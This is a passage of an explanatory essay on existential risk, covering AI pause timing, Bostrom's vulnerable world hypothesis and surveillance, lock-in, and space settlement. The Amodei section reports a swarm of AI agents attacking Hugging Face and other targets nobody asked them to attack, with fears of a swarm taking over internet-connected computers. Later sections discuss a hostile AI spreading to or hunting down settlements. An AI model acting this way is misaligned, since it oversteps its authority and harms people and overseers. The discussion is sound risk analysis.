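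Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could make things worse. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Development could move to less careful companies or countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

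State risk is decisive in Bostrom's model, but nearly all of it is ordinary death from disease and old age, which is not an existential risk. He sets it at 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% in this section's first example. If people cared only about humanity's survival, faced a state risk of 0.1% a year and could remove 10% of the remaining step risk each year, they should wait until the step risk had fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of nine.

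Much of the argument for haste therefore comes from counting only people alive today. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to study which timing would minimize existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done". In a much earlier paper, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

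### An extra year or two

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He says two developments changed his mind in the months before he published it in September. First, AI has begun to help build its own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand and control. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, along with other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over computers across the whole internet.

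Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He wants independent evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments, but he does not want to halt training.

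For Amodei, the main danger is a step risk, because it depends on how well prepared people are when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He also thinks that faster AI progress increases this risk. Safety research takes time, as policy does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case where it follows a fixed schedule, so people are less prepared at each level of capability if AI progresses faster.

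If humanity's survival is all that counts, such a short delay is easy to justify. With a state risk of 0.1% a year and a step risk of 10%, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the step risk below 9.8%. In Bostrom's model, which also includes the deaths during the delay, it would have to cut the step risk to about 5.5%. Amodei doesn't estimate how much a year or two would reduce the danger, but if he is right that the reduction would be large, the delay might well be worthwhile by both standards.

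Despite their different slogans, Bostrom and Amodei both think a pause is most useful late, when researchers can study very capable systems, and neither wants to give up the benefits of AI. They differ more on whether that late stage has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", in which developers must slow down enough to get through safely. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

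The follow-up also adds numbers to the general request. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of models will come before the most dangerous level. The voluntary waits would then total only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days each would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year Amodei hoped for, though the real delay would be shorter because researchers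 could keep working with older models during them.

Even two years of slower progress might not be enough to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that this would take many years. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than the delay he thinks necessary, so American companies couldn't slow down for that long alone without being overtaken.

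## Global coordination, wisdom and restraint

A slowdown lasting many years would work only if rival governments agreed on limits and could catch anyone who broke them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that humanity may also need to be able to agree on and enforce such limits to survive other inventions, some of which could arrive with almost no warning. If he is right, technological progress may not end the dangerous period unless global governance also changes.

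### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

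Nuclear weapons illustrate the role of luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard didn't know this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass was enough to cause a nuclear explosion.

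In that world, Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Foreign scientists would have made the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, the public might have supported confiscating glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Even if civilization collapsed, the danger would return when the survivors' descendants learned to make glass and electricity again.

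Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless civilization leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition has three parts. First, states can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, governments have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when they think their vital security is at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

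Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He sets the bar this low because such disasters would be bad enough that many people would accept drastic measures. But civilization could recover from them, so his hypothesis could be true even if existential risk were low. He mentions a stronger version about existential catastrophe but does not argue for it. He considers even the weaker version an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

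### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what would lead people to cause the disaster.

| Bostrom's label | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear power can destroy its rival's weapons by attacking first |
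| Type 2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight harm | Greenhouse gases warm the world by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends to unleash | A physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

Easy mass destruction is dangerous even if almost everyone is peaceful. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. If one in twenty of them each destroyed a different city, 400 cities would be destroyed.

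A first strike can be a danger even when no one wants destruction. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could hide enough nuclear weapons, especially in submarines, to retaliate after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side attacked first would have survived largely unharmed. Fear of being attacked first could then have driven either side to war.

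The hidden danger is the hardest to rule out, because experts can miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million tons, because one form of lithium that they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion did. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation rather than the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

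A vulnerability can be temporary. For example, the danger from easily made nuclear weapons would end if people developed an affordable way to prevent them from causing unacceptable damage. But Bostrom accepts that some weapons may have no adequate defence even at technological maturity. The world would then stay vulnerable permanently unless a change in how it is governed or in people's motives made it safe.

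### What leaving the condition would require

In theory, humanity could protect itself by giving up new technology. Bostrom rejects this because stopping all invention would be nearly impossible and would amount to permanent stagnation. Changing people's motives would help against some dangers. For example, a first strike would be much less of a worry between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

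Better motives, however, would do little to reduce the risk from easy mass destruction. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to several thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers (the "apocalyptic residual") would then save civilization only if the number needed lay between the new total and the old one, which is less than a third of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom estimates that this halving would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%.

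Bostrom therefore concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send recordings to AI systems, which alert a human officer if they detect suspicious behaviour. The officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

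States would have to build such a system in advance, because in an unfavorable case they might have only hours or days between the publication of a dangerous method and the first attack. Bostrom suggests that they could leave it mostly unused until they needed it.

Policing alone would not stop governments from attacking one another. It might make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Governance between states would not be enough if one person could release a virus that killed billions. Every country would then need effective policing, and some authority would need the power to compel any country that refused.

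Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's main evidence that governments won't reliably create such an authority when they need it. Both superpowers knew for decades that they might be annihilated. Yet the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament. The agreement that phased out CFCs is a hopeful exception, but governments gave up much less by accepting it.

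The strongest way to leave the semi-anarchic condition would be to form a singleton, which Bostrom thinks a mature civilization may need to avoid degenerating. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a world order with a single top authority that could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Unlike a treaty, which can fail when a powerful country withdraws, a singleton would by definition be able to stop anyone from ending its control.

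In his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests that history may be heading toward a singleton, since political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and multinational organizations. That trend is weak evidence that a singleton will come next. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, partly because large empires broke up. International organizations also depend on the consent of powerful countries, whereas a singleton could overrule them.

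### A tyranny that nobody can end

Bostrom acknowledges the main objection to concentrating so much power. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress", because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative that could prove better. He calls a surveillance system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He also warned in 2013 that such strong coordination could itself lead to permanent stagnation or a flawed realization.

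The abilities that would make a world government good at preventing catastrophe would also make it hard to remove. Past tyrannies have fallen to foreign armies, rebellions and succession disputes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects could not compare it with a freer country. Its surveillance would detect people planning a rebellion as easily as people building a bomb. Bostrom adds that an AI police force could suppress resistance without relying on human officers.

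The risk of tyranny also accumulates. Suppose a well-run singleton eliminated every other existential risk but had a 1% chance per century of turning into an irreversible tyranny. Over 100 centuries, that chance would grow to about 63%. A singleton could therefore provide existential security only if it were almost perfectly resistant to corruption for as long as it lasted.

Bostrom's low threshold for devastation makes the choice about universal surveillance harder. Civilization might recover from an attack that killed 15% of humanity, but not from an irreversible tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk should therefore be reluctant to accept much danger of permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster that people could survive. The case for surveillance is much stronger if the attack could kill everyone, or if similar attacks would continue until civilization could no longer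 recover.

Bostrom offers several replies but doesn't claim that they settle the matter. Any use of the surveillance system could require approval from several independent bodies, and software could hide all information that an investigation didn't need. A carefully designed system built in calm times might also prevent a worse one. He thinks that if terrorists had destroyed several cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

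The last reply is persuasive if a crisis of that kind is likely. If it never comes, humanity will have accepted a risk of tyranny for no benefit. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories and having only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while, but they wouldn't give anyone control over the whole world.

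### Looking into the urn

Bostrom concentrates on controlling people who might misuse an invention. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that directing invention itself makes more sense. Most technologies build on earlier ones, rather than arriving at random as the image of an urn suggests. Researchers could therefore map how possible technologies depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reached them.

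Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. A driver who doesn't know which of thousands of parts has failed doesn't have to buy a new car or monitor every part. A good mechanic has a rough map of how the parts work together and which ones tend to fail. He thinks a similar map of technology would make giving up particular inventions far more practical than Bostrom suggests.

Bostrom does pay some attention to the direction of research. He supports delaying dangerous technologies until protection against them exists, and he suggests that the balls in the urn might have different textures that give clues to their colours. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies rather than criticisms of them. He adds a research programme devoted to foresight.

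The map might be difficult to make, but Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte thought people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss the project, but they also show that even well-informed people can predict technology badly.

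Even an accurate map of future technologies could be dangerous, because it could show people who wanted to destroy civilization the easiest ways to do it. Bostrom warns that studying risks can increase them by revealing such information. Researchers would face Szilard's problem of explaining a danger without teaching people how to cause it. Governments would still have to stop anyone from developing the dangerous technologies, so foresight would reduce the need for global coordination but not remove it.

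Ćirković's other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of would-be attackers, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If so, heavy surveillance could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch.

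This is a plausible hypothesis, but a novel can't show how common the effect is. Bostrom's reasoning also limits its importance, because if halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it would probably increase the risk only slightly. A stronger objection to surveillance is that it could make a tyranny permanent.

### Wisdom as the missing achievement

Sagan and Ord describe the underlying problem as a lack of wisdom. Sagan warned that if people gain only power and not wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". The blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes Ord's hope that humanity will become "the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". On this view, better institutions would result from people's growing judgement, and people would use them well because they understood what was at stake.

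In his 2013 paper, Bostrom describes a similar goal in more detail. He wants humanity to reach a state that meets four conditions:

1. People have much greater knowledge and intelligence, and sounder judgement.
2. They are much better at solving global coordination problems.
3. They have much greater technological capabilities and resources.
4. Their values have not become corrupted along the way, and have improved if possible.

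Coordination and technology expand what humanity can do. Knowledge helps people predict the results of each choice, and uncorrupted values make them want to choose well. A tyranny could be knowledgeable, well coordinated and technologically advanced, so uncorrupted values are essential to distinguish the future Bostrom hopes for from one he fears.

According to *What is existential security*, Ord wants humanity first to reach existential security, then to undertake a "long reflection", and finally to achieve its potential. Reaching security involves reducing the most urgent risks and building lasting protection against future ones. During the long reflection, people would consider what kind of future is best before making irreversible choices.

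Ord thinks humanity can take its time. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies permanently out of reach every year, but the loss is only about one part in five billion. If humanity spent a thousand years on reflection, it would therefore lose about one part in five million of what it could ever reach. The delay would be worthwhile if that reflection raised the chance of a good future by even one in a million.

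But this holds only if humanity is already safe. At an existential risk of 0.1% per century, waiting a thousand years would carry a risk of about 1%, which is 50,000 times larger than the loss from cosmic expansion over the same period. This is a strong reason to put security first, as Ord does.

Reflection would also require restraint from nearly everyone. A country that began settling other stars, or a company that created billions of digital minds, could make an irreversible choice while everyone else was still discussing it. Preventing this for centuries might require an authority almost as powerful as a singleton. Whoever designed that authority would have to decide which choices to forbid, and those decisions could favor some futures over others before reflection began. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar doubt about keeping humanity's options open.

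### Will people become wise enough?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that Sagan and Ord say little about what wisdom is, why humanity would soon gain much more of it, or how it would reduce existential risk. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise during this century, as prejudice declines and people become more used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this reasonable but doubts that such moderate trends could lower the risk as much as the time of perils hypothesis requires.

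Thorstad then considers some of the civilizational virtues that Ord hopes for. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety instead of leaving each country to consider only its own people. But India and China each have more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people whose safety they consider by less than seven. For a country with 5%, it would multiply that number by twenty. He concludes that the importance of preventing a catastrophe would also grow at most twentyfold, which he thinks is far too little.

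This calculation probably underestimates what unity could do. It assumes that existential risk persists because countries spend too little on preventing it, but some of the risk comes from the rivalry between them. France and Germany fought major wars in 1870, 1914 and 1939, and hardly anyone now expects another between them. The danger fell because their relationship changed, not because each began spending twenty times as much on preventing war. If the great powers became equally friendly, the risk of nuclear war could fall by far more than a factor of twenty. Unity would do much less to prevent laboratory accidents or attacks by individuals.

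Ord also lists patience as a virtue. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and others could hold citizens' assemblies for the same purpose. Thorstad doubts that these would persuade people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. Israel's experience gives his doubt some support. Its parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001, but appointed no new commissioner after the first one's term ended in 2006.

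However, people might support the same policies for more immediate reasons. A voter who cares only about her children still has a reason to want protection from engineered pandemics. Patience matters most for precautions whose benefits to people alive today and their immediate descendants don't justify the expense.

Humanity could also have a long future without the abrupt drop in risk in Thorstad's model. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and growing wisdom halves it every century after that. The risk would take eleven centuries to reach 0.01%, but humanity would still have about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk fell by only a tenth each century, that chance would be about 12%. In both cases, wisdom would have to keep growing faster than new dangers for many centuries.

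Thorstad is right that nobody has shown this will happen. Wisdom can also decline, and a civilization that stayed safe only because each generation was wise would be at risk whenever one generation was not. A wise generation could build institutions that would keep later generations safe even if they were foolish. Such institutions would have to be very hard to change, so any mistakes in them would also be very hard to correct.

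### Lock-in, and whether safety is enough

Researchers use the term lock-in for a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that has become practically impossible to reverse. It can happen without a tyrant, and Ord worries that a harmful idea could spread and persist because it attracts followers, whether or not it is true. He suggests encouraging rigorous debate, so that which ideas survive depends more on whether they are true.

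In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, MacAskill examines how lock-in might happen. In the past, rulers died, later generations changed their minds, and rival societies overtook those that stood still. He argues that future technology could weaken each of these sources of change. Rulers might live indefinitely, people might design successors who share their values, and AI systems might enforce a constitution long after its writers have died. He thinks there is a substantial chance that some of this will happen this century. If so, decisions made during the dangerous period could shape the future long after it ends.

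The essay is part of a series called *Better Futures*, which argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter as much as survival itself. For example, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the average surviving future achieves only 10% of the value it could have had, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

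In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), another essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why humanity might survive and still achieve so little. Even a rich, free and peaceful society could make one great moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds or using the resources of space badly. If the value of the future depends on getting many things right and the effects multiply, moderate failures can together cause a huge loss. For example, a civilization that got ten such things 80% right would achieve only about 11% of the possible value.

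Bostrom's idea of flawed realization covers futures that achieve only a small part of their potential. His examples, such as a world of unconscious machines, are obvious disasters to anyone who accepts his description. Forethought's work adds that flawed realization may be common, and that the people living in such a future might consider it a success. It also points to losses outside Bostrom's categories. A future that achieves half of its potential isn't dismal enough to count as a flawed realization, but on the assumptions of the calculation above it loses as much value as a 50% chance of extinction.

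How much this matters depends on what makes a future good. On some moral views, a large population living long and happy lives would achieve nearly all the value that matters. On others, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, so even a pleasant future could miss almost all the value that was possible. People with different values might reach compromises that give each most of what they want, especially if they care about different things.

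Such compromises are possible only if no single group has enough power to ignore the others. A world government could protect humanity from nearly every weapon but also prevent the bargaining and moral criticism through which people might discover a better future. Dividing power among many groups would make that discovery easier but could leave in place the rivalries that Bostrom fears.

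## Settling other planets

Rivalry between groups is especially dangerous while they all live on one planet, where a war between two of them could kill everyone else. Sagan wanted people to settle other worlds so that some would survive whatever happened on Earth. Whether settling them would end the dangerous period depends on how many dangers could spread between worlds.

### Many worlds instead of one

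In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan wrote that with self-sufficient communities on many worlds, "our species would be insulated from catastrophe". An asteroid that struck one world would probably leave the others untouched. If people on one world damaged their ozone layer, the others could learn from the mistake. He also expected settlers to develop different values and kinds of society, which might help some of them survive unforeseen dangers.

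Sagan estimated that an impact large enough to threaten civilization happens about once in 200,000 years. Any civilization that lasts long enough will face one, so he thought every surviving civilization must eventually travel through space to stay alive. The risk is only about 0.05% per century, so it is a good reason to leave Earth at some point but little reason to do so soon.

Bostrom gives the same argument as one reason to expect low risk after technological maturity, but he doesn't claim that settlements would make humanity safe before then.

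Suppose humanity has *n* settlements, counting the Earth. In a given century, each has a chance *p* of dying out in a disaster of its own, independently of the others. There is also a chance *c* of a shared disaster that destroys them all. Humanity survives if the shared disaster doesn't happen and at least one settlement escapes its own disasters, so the chance of total loss is:

1 − (1 − c)(1 − pⁿ)

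The table gives the results when *p* is 10%.

| Settlements | No shared risk | Shared risk of 1% | Shared risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Without a shared risk, each new settlement makes total loss ten times less likely. If there is also a shared risk of 5% a century, the second settlement still helps a great deal, but the risk of total loss never falls below 5%, however many settlements people add. At 5% a century, humanity would have about a 36% chance of lasting twenty centuries, which is much better than its 4% chance on one planet but far from existential security.

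The survivors would also have to resettle any world whose settlement was destroyed. If nobody ever replaced a lost settlement, local disasters alone would have about a 52% chance of destroying all five within twenty centuries. That chance would fall to about 0.02% if the survivors replaced every loss by the start of the next century. Each settlement would therefore need enough people and industry to found others as well as support itself.

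### Which dangers would spread

Ord accepts that settlements would protect humanity well against disasters that strike each planet independently, but thinks many of the worst dangers are not independent. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) quotes *The Precipice*, where Ord says that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are more likely to strike one planet if they strike another. He expects a hostile AI to affect every planet if it affects any, and says the same of vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached.

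The damage from asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions is almost entirely confined to one planet. A natural pandemic would probably be confined too, because a journey to Mars takes months and most infections would become apparent on the way. An engineered pathogen is harder to classify, since someone who wanted to kill everyone could deliberately send it to other planets. A repressive government on Earth would have to conquer the settlements or win over their people. A hostile superintelligence might only need to send them a message, which would take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars.

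Thorstad points out that settling other planets protects best against the dangers that contribute least to pessimists' estimates of existential risk. Ord puts the total existential risk for the coming century at one in six, but the natural risk at only one in 10,000 and the risk from climate change at one in 1,000. Eliminating all the natural risk would lower the total from 16.67% to about 16.66%.

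Human-made dangers can be local too, so settlements might help more than this comparison suggests. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten. If AI were the only danger in his estimate that all settlements shared, a large number of settlements could reduce the total risk from about 17% to 10%. If engineered pandemics were also shared, the total would fall only to 13%. Either reduction would be very valuable, but the time of perils hypothesis requires a far larger one.

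Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine could take control of all life on Earth and then fail against "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Rendall replies that a hostile AI can spread by radio only if someone receives the signal. Some people would leave Earth to escape its civilization, and some might cut off communication specifically to protect humanity. They could use their own superintelligent AI to keep hostile messages out. Only a few such settlements would need to survive for humanity to have a long future.

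A commenter on the post objects that an AI able to destroy humanity on Earth could send probes instead of messages. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and people there would be easier to kill than people on Earth because they would depend on artificial habitats. Rendall thinks an attacker would need strange motives to pursue isolated settlers so far. The commenter answers that an AI with a reason to kill isolated people on Earth, such as wanting every resource, might have the same reason to kill people elsewhere.

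Isolation helps more if the settlements' defences would fail independently. Suppose a hostile AI on Earth has an 80% chance of destroying each of ten isolated settlements. Its chance of destroying all ten is about 11% if the outcomes are independent, but 80% if its method of attack works against either every settlement or none. The second case seems more realistic if the AI is much more intelligent than the settlers, though settlements with very different technologies might not share the same weakness.

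### Whether settlement would come in time

The time of perils hypothesis gives reducing risk enormous value only if the dangerous period is short. *High risk, low reward* considers Ćirković's argument that people in distant star systems would have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that distance might protect our remote descendants, but he expects settling enough star systems to take many millennia. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

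Distance also gives less warning of fast threats than of slow ones. If an attacker ten light-years away launched a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take 100 years to arrive. The settlers could see the launch after ten years, which would leave them 90 to prepare. A hostile message or a beam of light would arrive at the same time as the first sign that anyone had sent it.

Settlements within the solar system could come much sooner. In 1994 Sagan thought people could establish bases on Mars within a human lifetime, using existing technology and less than twice the space budgets of the time. More than three decades later, nobody has travelled there. A base that depends on supplies from Earth would fail soon after a catastrophe there cut them off, so protecting humanity would require a self-sustaining settlement, which might take much longer.

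Another commenter on Rendall's post argues that even a settlement dependent on Earth could help if it could outlast a disaster such as a nuclear winter and then send people back. This would help if Earth had lost its population but remained habitable, though not if a hostile AI still controlled it.

Rendall also suggests that some settlers might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. Settlers could not do this on any other planet in our solar system as it is now, because they would need machines to breathe. An industrial collapse that people on Earth would survive could therefore kill everyone on Mars.

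### Steering asteroids

Spacefaring could also create new dangers. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan gave the example of 1991 OA, an asteroid about a kilometre across that will pass within 4.5 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit in 2070. He calculated that nuclear explosions equivalent to 60 million tons of TNT, set off in the right way, would make it hit the Earth.

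When Sagan wrote, astronomers had catalogued only about 100 of an estimated 2,000 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. With so few known, an attacker might have had to wait a century for one that was easy to redirect. Sagan and his colleagues estimated that with a complete catalogue, finding a suitable asteroid and sending it into the Earth might take only a year. Astronomers have now found nearly all the asteroids of that size, so gaps in the catalogue no longer offer much protection.

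Sagan called the choice between developing this technology and doing without it the "deflection dilemma". He judged that someone was more likely to misuse it in the next century than a large asteroid was to strike naturally. Since humanity could probably wait centuries for a defence, he wanted people to find and study asteroids first, and to learn to move them only as political institutions became more trustworthy. He therefore did not see spacefaring as a substitute for better government on Earth.

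The idea of using asteroids as weapons is older than Sagan's warning. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces it to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s. In a 1964 book, Cole and Donald Cox proposed capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometres across as "the ideal deterrent system". They suggested an attacker might escape retaliation because the impact would look like a natural disaster.

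In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney wants to forbid any single government or company from changing an asteroid's orbit. He would give the task to a consortium of leading states, staffed by members of their armed forces. Shortly before NASA tested deflection in September 2022, he wrote that success would demonstrate a destructive capability far greater than that of nuclear weapons. NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and altered its orbit around a larger one. Deudney's claim overstates what the test showed, because nudging a small asteroid is much easier than steering a large one into a planet.

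The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* argues that asteroids make poor weapons. A small change in timing is enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth, but aiming one at the Earth requires great accuracy. An attacker might have to start years or decades ahead, and astronomers tracking the asteroid would probably notice. Nuclear weapons are quicker, more accurate and easier to hide.

These reasons to prefer nuclear weapons are strong for a government at war but weaker for someone who wants to kill everyone. Sagan estimated that an asteroid more than two kilometres across would strike with about 100 times the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. Still, a plan that needs rockets, nuclear explosives and years of secrecy is beyond most people who might want to carry it out.

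### Rivalry between worlds

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues more broadly that colonizing space "poses many severe threats" instead of making humanity safe. He also holds that using space as a path for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely. The Space Review lists the book's six main dangers from settlement, with Deudney's ratings, and answers each.

| Danger | Rating in *Dark Skies* | Reply in The Space Review |
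|---|---|---|
| Wars between worlds, and eventually between species | Catastrophic | Resources are plentiful in space, and settlers in fragile habitats have reason to avoid war |
| Deliberate asteroid attacks | Catastrophic | Asteroids are inferior to nuclear weapons |
| Military tension that weakens treaties on dangerous technologies | Serious | Nobody can predict the fate of treaties centuries ahead |
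| Threats from space that push the Earth towards totalitarian world government | Serious | Countries under similar threats have become both democracies and dictatorships |
| New species descended from settlers that destroy humanity | Existential | Evolution is slow, and people could engineer new species on the Earth anyway |
| Unknown dangers that more groups might trigger | Existential | People on one planet face unknown dangers too, and have nowhere else to survive |

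The Space Review's most important criticism is that Deudney doesn't compare these dangers with those of staying on one planet. In the shared-risk model, that comparison depends on whether settlement raises local or shared risk. If settlement doubled the local risk on every world to 20%, the chance of total loss with five settlements and a shared risk of 5% would still be only about 5%. But if settlement raised the shared risk to 15%, that chance would be about 15%, slightly higher than the 14.5% that humanity faced on one planet.

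An asteroid attack on the Earth would mostly endanger people on the Earth, so settling other planets could make humanity less likely to die out even if it made such attacks more common. People on the Earth might still reasonably object to settlement if it made their own deaths more likely. War between worlds is a stronger objection to the idea that settlement would make humanity safer, because it could destroy several worlds at once.

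The philosopher Phil (now Émile) Torres, drawing on Deudney's ideas, argues that such wars are likely. People on different planets would gradually evolve into different species, and they would live too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Thomas Hobbes similarly thought, in the seventeenth century, that people without a common ruler would live in fear and conflict. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that the chance of humanity's annihilation "could actually rise rather than fall".

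Rendall replies that the distances that prevent common government also make war difficult and often pointless. He notes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other because they have hardly any dealings. Deudney anticipates part of this reply. He compares the settled solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs", and warns that powerful lasers might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. But he accepts that even these weapons could not strike almost instantly across the outer solar system or between stars.

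Distance is therefore a good reason to expect fewer wars over territory or trade. It protects less against an attacker that wants to eliminate possible rivals before they become dangerous. Neither side has shown how common such attackers would be.

More settlements could also mean more places where someone might cause a shared disaster. One commenter on Rendall's post fears that a single civilization could destroy all the others by releasing self-replicating machines or triggering vacuum collapse. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance of a local disaster and a 0.1% chance of starting one that destroys every world. The risk of total loss falls from about 10% with one settlement to 0.4% with three, then rises to 1% with ten, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. If disasters of this kind are possible, spreading out is safe only if people can prevent nearly every settlement from causing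 one. That may require a common government, which distance makes difficult.

### Whether to wait

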